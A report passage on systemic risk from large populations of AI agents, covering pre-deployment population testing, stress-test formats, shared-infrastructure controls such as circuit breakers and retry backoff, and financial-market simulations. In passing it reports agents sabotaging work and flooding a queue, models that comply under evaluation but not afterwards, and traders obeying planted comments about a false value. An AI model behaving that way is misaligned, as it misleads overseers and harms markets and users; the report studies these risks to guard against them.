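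Knowing the class of failure is also not enough to predict when one will happen or how large it will be. Chiodo and Müller describe how British electricity suppliers prepare for the surge when a popular television programme ends and much of the country switches on the kettle. The suppliers can check the broadcast schedule for that surge, but they have no such schedule for smart appliances that all choose the same quiet hour, even though the resulting surge is of a familiar kind.

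Protective measures can also interact. The German cut-off and the counters in Virginia's data centres were both meant to handle a known kind of problem, and both became dangerous when many devices responded at once. Even after the German refit, SMARD, the German energy regulator's data service, warned in 2025 that the growing number of small solar installations was again becoming a risk to the grid's frequency, this time because they feed in power whether or not it is needed. A company that adds an emergency stop to each of its agents should therefore find out how stopping them all at once would affect everyone else.

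## How can a population of agents be tested before deployment?

Before deployment, a company can simulate the whole population of agents to see what would happen if they all stopped at once, or if a fourth agent joined a server that can handle three. This takes more work than testing a single agent because the tester also has to simulate the agents' surroundings, and the results of one run don't reliably predict those of the next.

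Suppose a company plans to open its job queue to agents that belong to its customers. A reasonable test would go like this:

1. Choose the agents. The mix should match what the company expects, including clumsy and outdated programs. Language-model agents should start with realistic histories, since the agents in the word-matching game showed no preference until they had something to remember.
2. Rebuild the queue with its real capacity, delays and error messages. A simulated queue that reported its load instantly would hide the overcorrection that old reports cause.
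3. Decide what counts as a collapse before seeing any results. One definition might be that the queue is still growing 100 steps after a disturbance.
4. Run many separate copies of the population with the same settings, like the parallel worlds in the song experiment.
5. Vary the number of agents, the delay, the capacity and how similar the agents are, first one at a time and then together. The limits depend on one another. The server with load reports can handle six agents if the reports are current, but only three if they are one step old.
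6. Add shocks, such as a burst of requests, an outage or an emergency stop. The server in the retry example ran smoothly until a burst arrived, then recovered from 100 extra requests but not from 150.
7. Record the share of runs that collapse at each setting.

The runs also have to be long enough, because both queues in the retry example were still shrinking three steps after the burst.

### How many runs are enough?

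If a fraction *p* of all runs collapse, the chance that *n* independent runs all survive is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest collapse rate that 20 clean runs leave plausible, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)²⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14.

A population that collapses about one time in seven could therefore pass 20 tests in a row, though it would need some luck.

| Runs, none of which collapsed | Highest collapse rate still plausible (95% confidence) |
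|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

With more than about 20 runs, dividing 3 by the number of runs gives nearly the same answer. The energy-reserve experiment had ten runs for each model and condition, and Emergence AI published one run of each simulated town. So few runs can show that a failure is possible, but not that it is rare.

Even a 1% collapse rate may be too high, depending on how much time a run represents. If each run simulates one day, a 1% rate means a 97% chance of at least one collapse within a year. Showing with the same confidence that the yearly risk is no more than 1% would take about 109,000 one-day runs without a collapse.

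Testers can apply a rare shock deliberately instead of waiting for it to happen. Suppose the danger is a burst of requests that happens about twice a year. The tester can start every run with a burst. If none of 300 such runs fails, the risk of failure is plausibly at most about 1% per burst, or 2% a year. This works only if the tester has thought of the right shock and knows roughly how often it happens.

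The runs also have to be independent. With the models' randomness switched off, Shimao and colleagues' committees gave identical results, so 300 exact repeats would have provided no more evidence than one run. A tester has to vary something that also varies in real use, such as the wording of requests or the order in which agents arrive.

These tests get expensive. With 50 agents that each act 100 times, 300 runs take 1.5 million model calls. Testing five values for each of the four variables in step 5 makes 625 combinations, which would take nearly a billion calls. The company could test more cheaply by running each combination 20 times and saving the full 300 runs for the settings it means to allow. Twenty runs will almost certainly include a collapse if the collapse rate is 30% or more. But testing only five values of each variable can miss a sharp threshold between them, such as the German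 solar panels' cut-off.

### Too many combinations

The tester also has to decide which agents to put together. A hundred different agents make 4,950 pairs, so testing each pair 300 times takes about 1.5 million runs.

A population could fail even if every pair of agents in it passed. In the ring of three internet networks that never settles, any two of the networks settle immediately, because one lacks its preferred neighbour and uses its direct path, and the other goes through it. There are 161,700 possible groups of three among 100 agents, and about 10³⁰ groups of all sizes. The number of copies also matters, because the server that fails with four identical agents works with three. Testing every combination is therefore infeasible for any large population, so testers need a way to guess which ones are worth running.

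### Looking for dangerous loops

Darius and colleagues at the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS developed Agentology, a graphical notation that could help with this. It has two kinds of diagram. A structure diagram has symbols for predictable programs, probabilistic programs and people. Different lines between them represent passing on information, communicating in both directions, and coordinating through the environment. A process diagram shows the order of events, with dashed arrows where a later event affects an earlier one in the next cycle.

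They use the diagrams with Fromm's classification of emergent behaviour, which depends on feedback between the whole system and its parts. If some of the feedback reinforces what the agents are doing and some restrains it, the system tends to reach an equilibrium. If all the feedback pushes one way, the system tends to be unstable, so the warning sign is a loop with nothing to oppose it.

One of their examples is an electricity market with automated traders:

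1. An optimistic forecast about renewable energy leads several trading programs to buy.
2. The price rises slightly, and programs that follow trends buy too.
3. The trade press reports the rise.
4. Programs that read the news treat the report as another reason to buy.

A forecast of plentiful wind or sun would normally lower electricity prices, so the first step is odd, but any other signal to buy could start the same loop. Nothing in this diagram pushes the price back down. Traders who sell when the price is far above the cost of generation would add an arrow that lowers it.

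Drawing such a diagram takes little effort and needs no access to anyone's code. A tester using one would flag the two booksellers, but would also flag them if their multipliers had produced a harmless price war. The server's diagram is also the same for three agents as for four. A tester could write the delay and strength of each reaction beside the arrows, but Agentology has no rules for calculating anything from them. Darius and colleagues acknowledge that it has "a syntax but not semantics" and that structure alone does not determine the effect.

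A search for loops would also miss some failures. In Virginia in 2024, the data centres mostly reacted to the same voltage dips rather than to one another, so there was no important loop to find. A structure diagram might still have helped somebody compare the power line's reconnection attempts with the data centres' counters by showing both on one page.

There is little evidence that the method works. Darius and colleagues apply it to scenarios they wrote themselves and to familiar examples such as echo chambers. A better test would be to give analysts diagrams of many real systems, some of which later failed, and see whether they could identify the ones that failed.

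### Measuring how close a population is to failure

Another approach is to look for numbers that change before a population fails. Bisconti and colleagues propose the idea of an "emergent systemic risk horizon", a boundary beyond which a group of models becomes unstable even though each model is still well behaved. They expect its position to depend on who communicates with whom, how hard the agents' reasoning is to follow, and how far their goals have drifted apart. They suggest four measurements:

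- contagion velocity, the time an error takes to reach half the agents
- misalignment diffusion, the share of agents that adopt a risky behaviour
- intent-opacity rate, the share of outputs whose reasons nobody can reconstruct from the records
- goal drift, the gap between the agents' original goals and their behaviour after long interaction

How fast an error spreads depends heavily on how the agents are connected. Suppose one of 100 agents makes an error. If every agent that has the error passes it to one new agent per round, it reaches half the population in six rounds. If the agents form a chain and only the latest one passes it on, that takes 49 rounds.

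Bisconti and colleagues present these measurements as a preliminary set, leave the experiments to later work, and give no values at which a tester should worry. The measurements are also much better suited to detecting some failures than others. They might well have picked up the sabotage among Anthropic's agents. But on the server with four agents, the swings in load grow until the server fails, even though no error spreads, anyone can reconstruct the reason for each action, and every agent keeps its original goal.

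For failures like that, a tester can disturb a small population and measure how quickly it recovers. When load reports are one step old, each step eventually shrinks the swings in the server's load to about 55% of their previous size with one agent, 77% with two and 95% with three. The squares of these factors are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, so each agent adds 0.3. A fourth should bring the square to 1.2, so the swings would grow by about 10% per step. The tester could therefore predict the failure without running four agents together.

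This prediction works because the server approaches its limit gradually and all its agents react in proportion to the load. Devices that share a cut-off, like the German panels, give no such warning.

### A stress test for fifty firms

If the agents belong to competitors, the tester may not be able to get access to them. Financial regulators have had a similar problem, and the Bank of England has found a partial solution.

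An ordinary stress test checks whether one bank could survive a crisis. In June 2023 the Bank of England launched a "system-wide exploratory scenario" to find out how the actions of the whole network of firms could amplify a shock (Insurance Journal, *Bank of England Finds Non-Bank Financial Firms Pose Wider Risks in Crisis*, 2024). About 50 banks, insurers, pension schemes, hedge funds and other firms took part (Financial Institutions News, *BoE publishes system-wide stress test results*, 2024). The Bank describes the exercise as the first of its kind in the world (Bank of England, 2024).

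In the Bank of England's system-wide exploratory scenario, every firm received the same hypothetical crisis, in which geopolitical tensions suddenly escalated and yields on British government and company bonds jumped. Each firm worked out how the crisis would affect it and how it would respond, according to MoneyAge's *BoE launches first system-wide exploratory scenario exercise*. The Bank then studied the combined effect of those responses. It set a deadline of January 2024 for the first answers and planned a second round for later that year, according to its *Launch of the scenario phase of the system-wide exploratory scenario*.

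A made-up case shows why a second round is useful. Ten funds each need £1 billion in cash and plan to borrow it from the same banks, which are willing to lend £6 billion in total. Each plan is sensible, and each fund would pass a test on its own. Adding up the ten answers shows a shortfall of £4 billion. In the second round, the organisers can tell the funds that they will get only part of the money and ask what they would do next. If the funds would sell bonds, prices would fall further and other firms would have to react.

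The real exercise had a similar result. The system proved fairly resilient, but firms other than banks had overestimated their access to cash, according to Hedge Fund Law Report's *Bank of England's First System-Wide Exploratory Scenario Involved Hedge Fund Default*. A firm can easily make that mistake if it doesn't know how many others are counting on the same lenders.

Insurance Times reported that the exercise did not test firms' individual resilience and that the Bank would publish nothing about individual firms, which gave them some reason to be frank. The Bank has since begun a second exercise, on private markets. Participants received its scenario, a severe global recession lasting five years, in June 2026 (Bank of England, *Private markets system-wide exploratory scenario*, 2026). The final report is due in early 2027.

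The same format could work for software agents. An organiser would send every company the same simulated conditions, each company would run its own agents privately, and the organiser would combine their actions and send back the new conditions. No company would have to reveal its models or prompts. In one respect this should work better than it does for banks, because a company can run the actual program and report what it did, while a bank can only say what its staff would probably do in a crisis.

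Two rounds would be far too few, though. After two steps with old load reports, the server's load is 10 units above the ideal level with three agents and 20 below it with four, so the problem looks almost solved in both cases. The companies would need to connect their agents to the exercise automatically so that it could run for hundreds of rounds.

### Money for better testbeds

Realistic simulations of this kind hardly exist yet for language-model agents owned by different companies. In June 2026, Google DeepMind announced up to $10 million for research on how large groups of agents behave (*Investing in multi-agent AI safety research*). Its partners are Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) and Google's philanthropic arm, Google.org.

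Schmidt Sciences' detailed call, *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, treats the lack of realistic and reproducible testbeds as the first major bottleneck. It asks for simulations that can hold a realistic number of agents, reproduce how the most advanced models behave, and let other researchers repeat the results. The simulations must also keep any dangerous behaviour confined, and their designers should be able to state the real conditions under which the results hold. The other three research areas are the science of agent networks, the infrastructure agents use to interact, and methods for overseeing agents. For the first of these, the call asks for models that predict how collective behaviour changes with the size and variety of the population, which would reduce the number of combinations that testers have to run.

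The call excludes toy systems, such as simple repeated games, unless applicants have a credible way to extend the results to agents with tools and lasting memory. Many of the experiments on language-model agents so far would probably not meet that condition. The exclusion makes sense for a programme focused on realistic testbeds, but toy systems let researchers calculate the right answer and check a simulation against it.

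It is hard to make a test both realistic and large, because advanced models are expensive to run in large numbers. The call suggests that smaller models, trained to imitate the advanced ones, might stand in for them. But these substitutes could make a population look either more dangerous or safer than it is. Smaller models tended to herd more in the song experiment but overloaded the shared resource less in Mori and Johnson's four-agent games.

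The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* offers grants of up to $1 million for one or two years, and the budget would cover ten grants of the maximum size. Companies can join a project but cannot lead one. Applications closed on 8 August 2026, and the funders planned to notify applicants in the autumn. They do not appear to have announced any awards by early December, so results from the funded projects are unlikely before late 2027.

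### Can the results be trusted?

A simulation can match the real system's overall behaviour and still be wrong about the agents in it. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) tested language models against records of a large experiment with people. Each player had a position in a network and chose every round whether to cooperate with its neighbours. Two neighbours who both cooperated got 7 points each, a player who defected against a cooperator got 10, and everyone else got nothing. The prompts called the choices "green" and "brown" to make it harder for the models to recognise a famous game.

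The nine models tested behaved very differently from one another. The main comparison used a version of Meta's Llama 4 because its average was closest to people's. As in the human experiment, cooperation among its agents generally fell early and then levelled off. On a regular grid of 625 players, the agents cooperated 29% of the time and people 37%.

Individual agents matched individual people much less well. People on the grid varied more than the agents in how often they cooperated, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points compared with 7. After defecting, the agents on the grid also responded to their neighbours' cooperation in the opposite direction from people. Replacing a fifth of the agents with random players brought some measures closer to the human data, but the agents' decision rules still differed from people's.

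This experiment used models in place of people, and a population test uses simulated agents in place of deployed ones. The same mistake is possible in both. Suppose the real server has three agents that each correct 30% of the excess load, and a tester simulates it with 18 agents that each correct 5%. Both groups correct 90% in total, so their load curves are identical. If one more agent joins, the simulated group corrects 95% and still settles, but the real group corrects 120% and doesn't settle. A tester who compared only the total load would wrongly approve the extra agent. Comparing how individual agents respond to the same situation would reveal the difference.

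*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) recommends combining several kinds of evidence. A company would run simulations, study records from real use, compare the results with suitable baselines and have people try to make the system fail. It would also test in stages, moving to settings where failure would be more serious only as confidence in the system grows. The guidance covers agents controlled by one organisation, which can decide what to include in the test.

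When a test involves several organisations, the agents that matter most may be missing. A trading firm has commercial reasons to keep its best program out of a shared simulation. If the owner of the fourth agent on a server doesn't take part, the tester can run only the other three, and the server may pass without the fourth ever being tested. Letting firms run their own agents, as in the Bank of England's format, makes it easier for them to take part, but they could still enter a more cautious version than the one they use. Agents may also behave differently under test. Bisconti and colleagues list this among their risks, describing models that comply during evaluation but not afterwards.

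Finally, the population will change after the test. If 100 owners each update their agent once a month, one of the agents changes about every seven hours, so the population may be different by the time a long series of test runs finishes. A verdict of "safe" would soon be out of date. A result stated as limits would stay useful for longer, for example that the server can take up to three agents, each correcting no more than 30% of the excess, with load reports at most one step old. The operator would then need to monitor the live system after deployment to check whether it is still within those limits.

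## What can be built into shared infrastructure to limit the damage?

An operator who knows that a server can handle only three agents can watch for a fourth, but can also have the server enforce the limit, whether or not the agents' owners cooperate. Other failures need other controls, and most controls have drawbacks even when nothing is going wrong. Reid and colleagues add that an organisation can apply fewer of them on its own once its agents deal with outsiders.

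| What goes wrong | Control | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Agents flood a service | Rate limits and admission control | Some legitimate requests fail |
| Agents act at the same moment | Random delays and growing retry intervals | Longer waits |
| Actions reach other agents too fast | Reserve capacity and deliberate delay | Idle equipment, slower service |
| Agents make the same choice | A mix of models | Some users don't get the model they prefer |
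| Each action triggers the next | Automatic halts | Nobody can act, including people who need to |

### Turning requests away

A rate limit caps how often each agent may ask for something. Anthropic's agents flooded a job queue with programs, ten of which would together send 300 requests a second. Limiting each program to one request every ten seconds would cut that to one a second. But the limit would not add slots, and every program would still have a reason to ask as often as it could. A waiting list removes that reason, because an agent with a place in line gains nothing by asking again.

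Rate limits also depend on the operator knowing which agents share an owner. Otherwise, an owner with a hundred agents gets a hundred allowances.

Admission control instead limits the total number of requests a server holds at once, and it can stop a retry storm. In the earlier example, a server answered 35 requests per step and received 30 new ones, and clients sent a request again if it went unanswered for four steps. A burst of 150 extra requests caused a permanent overload. Suppose the server holds at most 140 requests and refuses the rest immediately. It can answer 140 requests in four steps, so it answers every request it accepts before the client would send it again. When the burst arrives, the server refuses 40 requests. Those clients try again four steps later, and it refuses 20 of their requests. After another four steps it has room for every request, and by step 29 the queue is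 empty.

It is worth refusing sixty requests to avoid a collapse. But each refusal has to take little work, since a server that does half the work of answering a request before rejecting it saves much less. The operator also has to decide which requests to refuse, and may want to accept payments ahead of status checks.

### Spreading retries out

Suppose a service that can answer 50 requests a second fails briefly, and 1,000 clients retry the moment it comes back. The service needs 20 seconds to answer them all, so if clients give up after 5 seconds, it answers only 250 in time. The other 750 then send their requests again, all at once, while the old copies are still in the queue.

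Now suppose each client first waits for a random time between 0 and 60 seconds. On average, 1,000/60 ≈ 17 requests arrive per second. The standard deviation is √(1,000 × 1/60 × 59/60) ≈ 4, so the busiest second of the minute will probably have about 27 requests, well within the server's capacity. The wait has to be random, because 1,000 clients that all waited exactly 60 seconds would collide a minute later.

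With random delays, the average client waits 30 seconds, while a queue would serve everyone within 20. Random delays are therefore most useful when the operator can't make clients wait in line.

Lengthening the retry interval after each failure helps when nobody knows how many clients there are. If 10,000 clients spread their requests over 60 seconds, about 167 arrive each second. A server that can answer 50 a second answers 3,000 in that minute and refuses 7,000. If the refused clients spread their next attempts over 120 seconds, about 58 arrive each second, and the server answers 6,000 more. The last 1,000 spread theirs over 240 seconds and arrive at about 4 a second. The drawback, also seen in Ethernet capture, is that clients that have failed most often wait longest, so newer clients can overtake them.

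Language-model agents should get their random delays from ordinary software. Ballestero and colleagues found that copies of a model often give the same answer even when they are trying to differ, so a thousand copies asked to choose a random delay might well choose similar ones.

### Slack, and two kinds of delay

Reserve capacity would also have saved the server in the retry example. If it could answer 45 requests per step instead of 35, it would clear all 180 waiting requests within four steps without refusing any. But on an ordinary day a third of its capacity would be idle, up from a seventh. If such bursts come only twice a year, refusing 60 requests each time would usually cost less than maintaining the extra capacity.

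Deliberate delay loosens coupling if it slows the agents' actions without slowing their information, as with the four agents that share a server.

Delay can also backfire when it affects only some agents. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, simulated a market with 500 institutions and tried a "speed bump" that slowed some of the trading. Their equations had predicted a slight improvement, but the simulated market became less stable because fast AI traders withdrew and slower traders couldn't replace them.

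### Do different models behave differently enough?

Pairing different models cut collisions by two-thirds in Ballestero and colleagues' naming tasks, which suggests that an operator could reduce correlated behaviour by encouraging a mix of models. Ross, So and colleagues (2026) give reasons to doubt this in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*. They asked seven models how they would trade in 64 invented market situations. From each model's answers they removed the part explained by the gap between the price and the asset's true value, then compared what was left. Among the 21 possible pairs, the remainders were more alike when the two models scored higher on general tests. Whether the same company made both models had no clear effect.

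Combining models cancels only the independent part of their behaviour. In this experiment, adding models could not reduce the variance of the average remainder below about half that of a single model, which limited the reduction in standard deviation to about 30%. Ross and colleagues conclude that using more providers doesn't address the main cause of correlation.

However, the remainder may include sensible reactions to the situations, which also differed in recent price trends, volatility and analysts' opinions. Capable models may respond to these differences more consistently than weak ones do. The 21 pairs come from only seven models, so they are not independent of one another. A mix of models probably helps most when many answers are equally good, as with names for a branch in a code repository, and much less when the evidence favours one answer.

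Agreement can be useful when agents have accurate information. In Ross and colleagues' simulated markets, replacing random traders with accurately informed language models kept the price closer to the true value. The experimenters then showed every agent eight comments per round claiming that the stated value was 25–30% too high and telling the agents to trade on the lower value. When all the traders were language models, the price strayed five to seven times as far from the true value as it did with random traders alone, partly because the models were following instructions. Each market used only one model, but mixing models would hardly help if they all believed the same false report.

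### How a stock market stops itself

Trading halts are the best-documented example of an automatic stop. When falling prices make programs sell, and their selling lowers prices further, a halt breaks the loop and gives buyers time to appear.

The thresholds have been hard to set. The New York Stock Exchange gives their history in the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rule Change* (2021). After the Dow Jones index fell 22.6% on 19 October 1987, US exchanges agreed to stop trading if the index lost 250 points in a day, which was about 12% at the time. They later raised the threshold to 350 points, but by 27 October 1997 share prices had risen so much that 350 points was only a 4.5% fall. A fall of that size stopped trading for half an hour that day. Prices dropped again when trading resumed and reached a second threshold, which closed the market for the day. The exchanges then switched to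 percentage thresholds, starting at 10%. The Dow fell about 9% in the Flash Crash of 2010, which was not enough to trigger a market-wide halt.

The present thresholds date from 2012 and refer to the S&P 500's fall from the previous day's close.

| Level | Fall | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 15-minute halt | Trading continues |
| 2 | 13% | 15-minute halt | Trading continues |
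| 3 | 20% | Market closes for the day | Market closes for the day |

If the index closed at 7,000 yesterday, the thresholds today are 6,510, 6,090 and 5,600. Level 1 and Level 2 can each stop trading only once a day.

Individual shares have their own protection. The SEC approved a trial of single-stock halts in June 2010, a month after the Flash Crash, and a system of price bands in May 2012, according to its *Investor Bulletin*. For the most heavily traded shares, a typical band runs from 5% below to 5% above the average price over the past five minutes, according to the US government's investor page *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*. If that average is $100, nobody can trade the share below $95 or above $105. Other shares have wider bands. If a share's price reaches the edge of its band and doesn't come back within 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes.

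These bands would have blocked the absurd trades of May 2010, but they don't stop a slow decline, because they move with the price. A share that lost 1% every five minutes would be down about 11% after an hour without reaching the edge of its band.

The market-wide halts took effect four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. The exchange concluded that they had calmed the market without doing harm. Prices became steadier after trading resumed, and every S&P 500 share reopened within 15 minutes of the halt ending. But there were no comparable days without a halt, so it is hard to tell how much of the calm the halts caused.

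### Selling before the door closes

China had a much worse experience with the market-wide circuit breaker it introduced in January 2016. The breaker stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. Prices fell through both thresholds on 4 January and again on 7 January, and regulators suspended the breaker within days. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* found that it had failed to stabilise the market, delayed the discovery of fair prices and contributed to volatility.

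One explanation is that investors hurry to sell before a halt traps them, which makes the halt more likely. Economists call this the magnet effect. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) derives it from a mathematical model and reports supporting market data. According to MIT Sloan, the researchers compared model markets with and without a breaker. As prices approach the threshold, volatility and trading rise sharply, and so does the chance of a halt.

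Suppose an investor who has to sell today sees a 50% chance that the market will close early. If being stuck overnight would cost 3% on average, the expected cost of waiting is 1.5%, so it makes sense to sell now even at a price 1% lower. If the halt would last only 15 minutes and cost 0.5%, the expected cost of waiting is 0.25%, and it is better to wait. This may be why the magnet effect seemed stronger in China, where the second threshold closed the market and was only two percentage points beyond the first. The American halts of October 1997 had a similar design, and according to the exchange's history, the closeness of the thresholds may have added to the selling there too.

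The New York exchange sees no evidence of a magnet effect at the present 7% and 13% thresholds. On 11 March 2020 the index fell by as much as 6.07% but did not reach 7%. After the four halts it fell further, but never as far as 13%. These are weak tests, because any rush to avoid the first halt would have come before the 7% threshold, and on three of the four days the index crossed that threshold within six minutes of opening. On 16 March it took one second. The exchange's working group drew no conclusion about the 20% threshold, which would close the market for the day, because there are no data.

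Studies of other designs also disagree. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) found the opposite of a magnet effect when individual shares approached their daily price limits. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* accepts that a price threshold attracts prices and suggests triggering halts by volatility instead, which weakens the effect in its model. The safest conclusion is that halts should be short and their thresholds far apart. These choices probably matter more for software agents than for people, since agents can immediately calculate the cost of being unable to trade during a halt, and copies of one model may reach the same answer at the same time.

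### AI agents that manage household savings

It would be better to prevent the agents from all selling at once. Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, tested ways to do this in a simulation published in October. In the simulation, thousands of households each have an agent that forms a view of the market, chooses investments, checks the risk and trades. The market consists of shares in 20 large US companies, with price movements drawn from real daily returns between 1990 and 2022. In the main version, the agents manage 5% of the market. They are formulas, not language models, and their rules never change. Kohli set how similar the agents' views were using estimates from Ross and colleagues.

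The trouble starts with rules meant to protect clients. Half the agents follow a volatility target. For a client with 60% of their savings in shares, the target is 12% a year, roughly that portfolio's volatility in normal times. If measured volatility doubles to 24%, the agent halves the client's shareholding. Every agent measures volatility the same way, so they sell together. Their sales lower prices and raise measured volatility, which leads to more sales. In addition, 30% of the agents halve a client's exposure when the portfolio is more than 15% below its peak. Clients also consult their agents more after large price moves, which adds to the trading.

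Kohli measured the damage by how far the agents themselves pushed the index down over five days, using the fall that was exceeded only 1% of the time. That fall was between 1.4% and 2% in different sets of runs. It was 1.5 to 1.9 times as large as with automated advisers that held the same views but reviewed each client only once a month, on staggered dates. The table shows how much each control changed it.

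| Control | Change in the worst falls | Clients' yearly return, adjusted for risk |
|---|---|---|
| Ten equal model providers | No clear change | No clear change |
| More personalised views | +6% | +0.41 points |
| Strong random noise in each agent's views | +12% | −2.26 points |
| Sales spread over five days | −24% | +0.40 points |
| Daily cap on the agents' combined trading | −35% | No clear change |
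| Different risk settings for different clients | −52% | No clear change |
| The last three together | −63% | +0.36 points |

The controls that worked changed when and how the agents sold. Changing the agents' opinions didn't help, and adding noise to those opinions only made them trade more. The best control also depended on the rule that caused the selling. Varying the settings worked much better against volatility targets, and spreading out sales worked better against the 15% rule. Kohli's simplified theory had suggested the reverse.

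The combined controls cut the worst falls by 59–70% under 14 alternative sets of assumptions. In those runs, their effect on clients ranged from a loss of 1.03 percentage points a year to a gain of 2.73, and none of the estimates was clearly different from zero. Kohli reasonably calls this "no measurable cost", but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a cost that clients would care about.

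Kohli also replayed past crises with agents managing 10% of the market. The agents deepened the 2020 market decline by 8.6 percentage points without the combined controls and by 2.5 with them. In the slower decline of 2008, the agents sold early and the final low was slightly less deep.

### Does it matter if the agents share a model?

Kohli concludes that relying on a few models causes crowding in individual shares but does not make the whole market sell. An agent that favours one share usually sells another to buy it. If many agents have the same preference, they push one price up and another down, but take little money out of the market.

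The first half of this conclusion has weaker support than the second. When agents traded strongly on their views, switching to ten equal providers reduced the measure of crowding by only about 5%. In the main version the change was 1%, too small to distinguish from chance. Personalised views reduced crowding by 10–15%, so similar opinions seem to matter, but the number of providers matters much less.

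Monoculture is more dangerous in other models from 2026. Meng and Chen's theory multiplies the market's worst losses by 1/(1 − *r*). To get *r*, they multiply the share of institutions using AI, the similarity of those institutions' signals, and how strongly AI predictions affect the values they predict, then divide by how far a trade moves the price. They estimate *r* at 0.15 to 0.35, which makes the worst losses 18–54% larger. If *r* were 0.35, halving the similarity alone would cut the extra loss from 54% to 21%.

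Oddly, the danger in this formula grows when each trade moves the price less, whereas in Kohli's equations selling feeds on itself more when each trade moves the price more. In Meng and Chen's simulation, a rule limiting similarity helped only modestly, perhaps because it lowered the figure only from 0.6 to 0.5. Limiting how far institutions could rely on AI over human judgement worked better, reducing volatility by 26%. Their AI systems learn from prices affected by earlier predictions, so they are not static agents.

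A simpler difference, the number of assets in each market, explains much of the disagreement. Meng and Chen's market and Ross and colleagues' market each have a single asset. Agents there can't move money from one share to another, so when they share an opinion, they all buy or all sell the same asset. Kohli's market has 20 different shares, and shared opinions mostly cancel out across them.

The effects of a shared opinion stop cancelling out when the opinion is about the market as a whole. Kohli tested this by making one provider's agents too pessimistic for five days. If that provider served 80% of clients, the index fell by up to 1.05%. If it was one of ten equal providers, the index fell by 0.19%. When the same error affected every provider, the fall was about 1.2% regardless of the number of providers. A mix of models therefore limits the damage from one provider's mistake, but not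 from a mistake that all providers make.

A mix of agents may also be less varied than it looks. Qiu and Han (2026), in *Representation Homogeneity and Systemic Instability in AI-Dominated Financial Markets*, suggest that agents can make different forecasts in calm times but still overlook the same warning signs, because they process information in similar ways. They designed a test of this idea, but their draft paper reports no results. If they are right, an operator who checks only whether agents usually disagree could overestimate the protection a mix provides.

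### Controls that get in each other's way

A control that protects one part of a system can overload other parts. Suppose three servers each run at 80% of capacity, and agents switch to another server when one rejects their requests. If a safety rule shuts one down, the other two each face demand of 120% of their capacity, and the same rule may then shut them down too.

Stock exchanges halt together to try to keep sellers from moving to a market that is still open, but the timing is imperfect. In March 2020 the Chicago futures exchange halted trading manually, about a minute after each halt in shares began. Investors traded about 4,400 contracts in those gaps, according to the SEC notice. Options exchanges had to cancel about 5,000 trades made after the halts. Fast agents could trade a lot in a minute, though these figures don't show that sellers moved from one market to another.

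Two controls can also strengthen each other's side effects. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) studied a small group of Chinese shares that hit their daily price ceilings during a market collapse. By one measure, the ceiling's pull on prices became six times as strong when the market index was within 3% of a market-wide halt. Kohli's controls interacted more helpfully. Used alone, the cap on combined trading took effect on 15% of days, but on less than 1% when agents also spread out their sales and used varied risk settings.

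Identical safeguards can turn many small reactions into one large one, as the volatility targets did in Kohli's simulation and the cut-off on German solar panels could have done. The settings that protect each agent or client should therefore usually differ from one to the next. A market-wide halt, however, needs to be the same on every exchange, because trading can move to any exchange that stays open.

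The end of a halt needs planning too, because all the agents can resume at once. Stock exchanges collect orders during a halt and reopen each share with an auction, which reduces the advantage of being first. A job queue that had stopped 1,000 agents could readmit them at random times over the next minute.

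## Who would have to act, and what do present rules require?

A company can make its own agents restart at random times after a halt, but it can't make a competitor's agents do the same. Reid and colleagues therefore sort deployments into three tiers by the least governance that any two interacting agents share. Under singular governance, one organisation runs every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations share an environment and have agreed to its rules, as sellers do when they join a marketplace. In an open environment, such as the public internet, agents interact with no common authority.

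| Tier | Who can see the whole population? | Who can stop it? | What can nobody do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular | The owner, if it joins up the agents' separate records | The owner | List in advance everything the agents might do |
| Federated | The platform's operator, if members share their data | The operator, but only on its own platform | Undo a completed deal without the other side or a dispute process |
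| Open | Nobody | Nobody, since each owner can stop only its own agents | Make every agent carry an identity, or halt a failure across all platforms |

A company can change tier without noticing. For example, a help desk built for human customers is no longer in the singular tier once a customer sends an agent to use it.

### Two hundred clinics buying gloves

Suppose 200 clinics have purchasing agents that buy gloves through one marketplace. Each clinic uses 100 boxes a week, so together the clinics use 20,000, and suppliers can deliver up to 22,000. Every agent follows the same sensible rule, which is to order 100 boxes a week, or 200 if the marketplace has fewer than 20,000 in stock.

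A late shipment leaves the stock at 18,000. All the agents double their orders, to 40,000 boxes, which uses up the stock and the week's 22,000 new boxes. The next week the agents see no stock and order another 40,000. The shortage lasts as long as they follow this rule, even though the clinics now receive more gloves on average than they use.

A limit of 100 boxes per clinic would have ended the problem in the first week, because stock would have risen to 20,000 and the agents would have gone back to their normal orders. If the limit starts only after stock has run out, rebuilding the stock takes ten weeks.

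Who can impose this limit depends on who owns the agents. If one hospital group owns all the clinics, its managers can add up the orders and change the rule. If the clinics are separate businesses, each sees only its own order, which is probably within its agent's spending limit. The marketplace can see all 40,000 boxes and limit every buyer's orders. But if the agents buy from dozens of suppliers' own websites, nobody sees the total, and a supplier that limits orders just sends the agents to its competitors.

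### Authority is not the same as control

An owner with authority over every agent can still miss what they do together. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) describes a financial firm with one agent that advises on deals and another that trades, separated by a rule against sharing confidential information. If the advisory agent reads about a pending deal and then asks the trading agent for help, the reply may leave it with information that the firm meant to keep apart. Neither agent has broken a rule on its own, and the firm can detect the problem only by reading both agents' records together.

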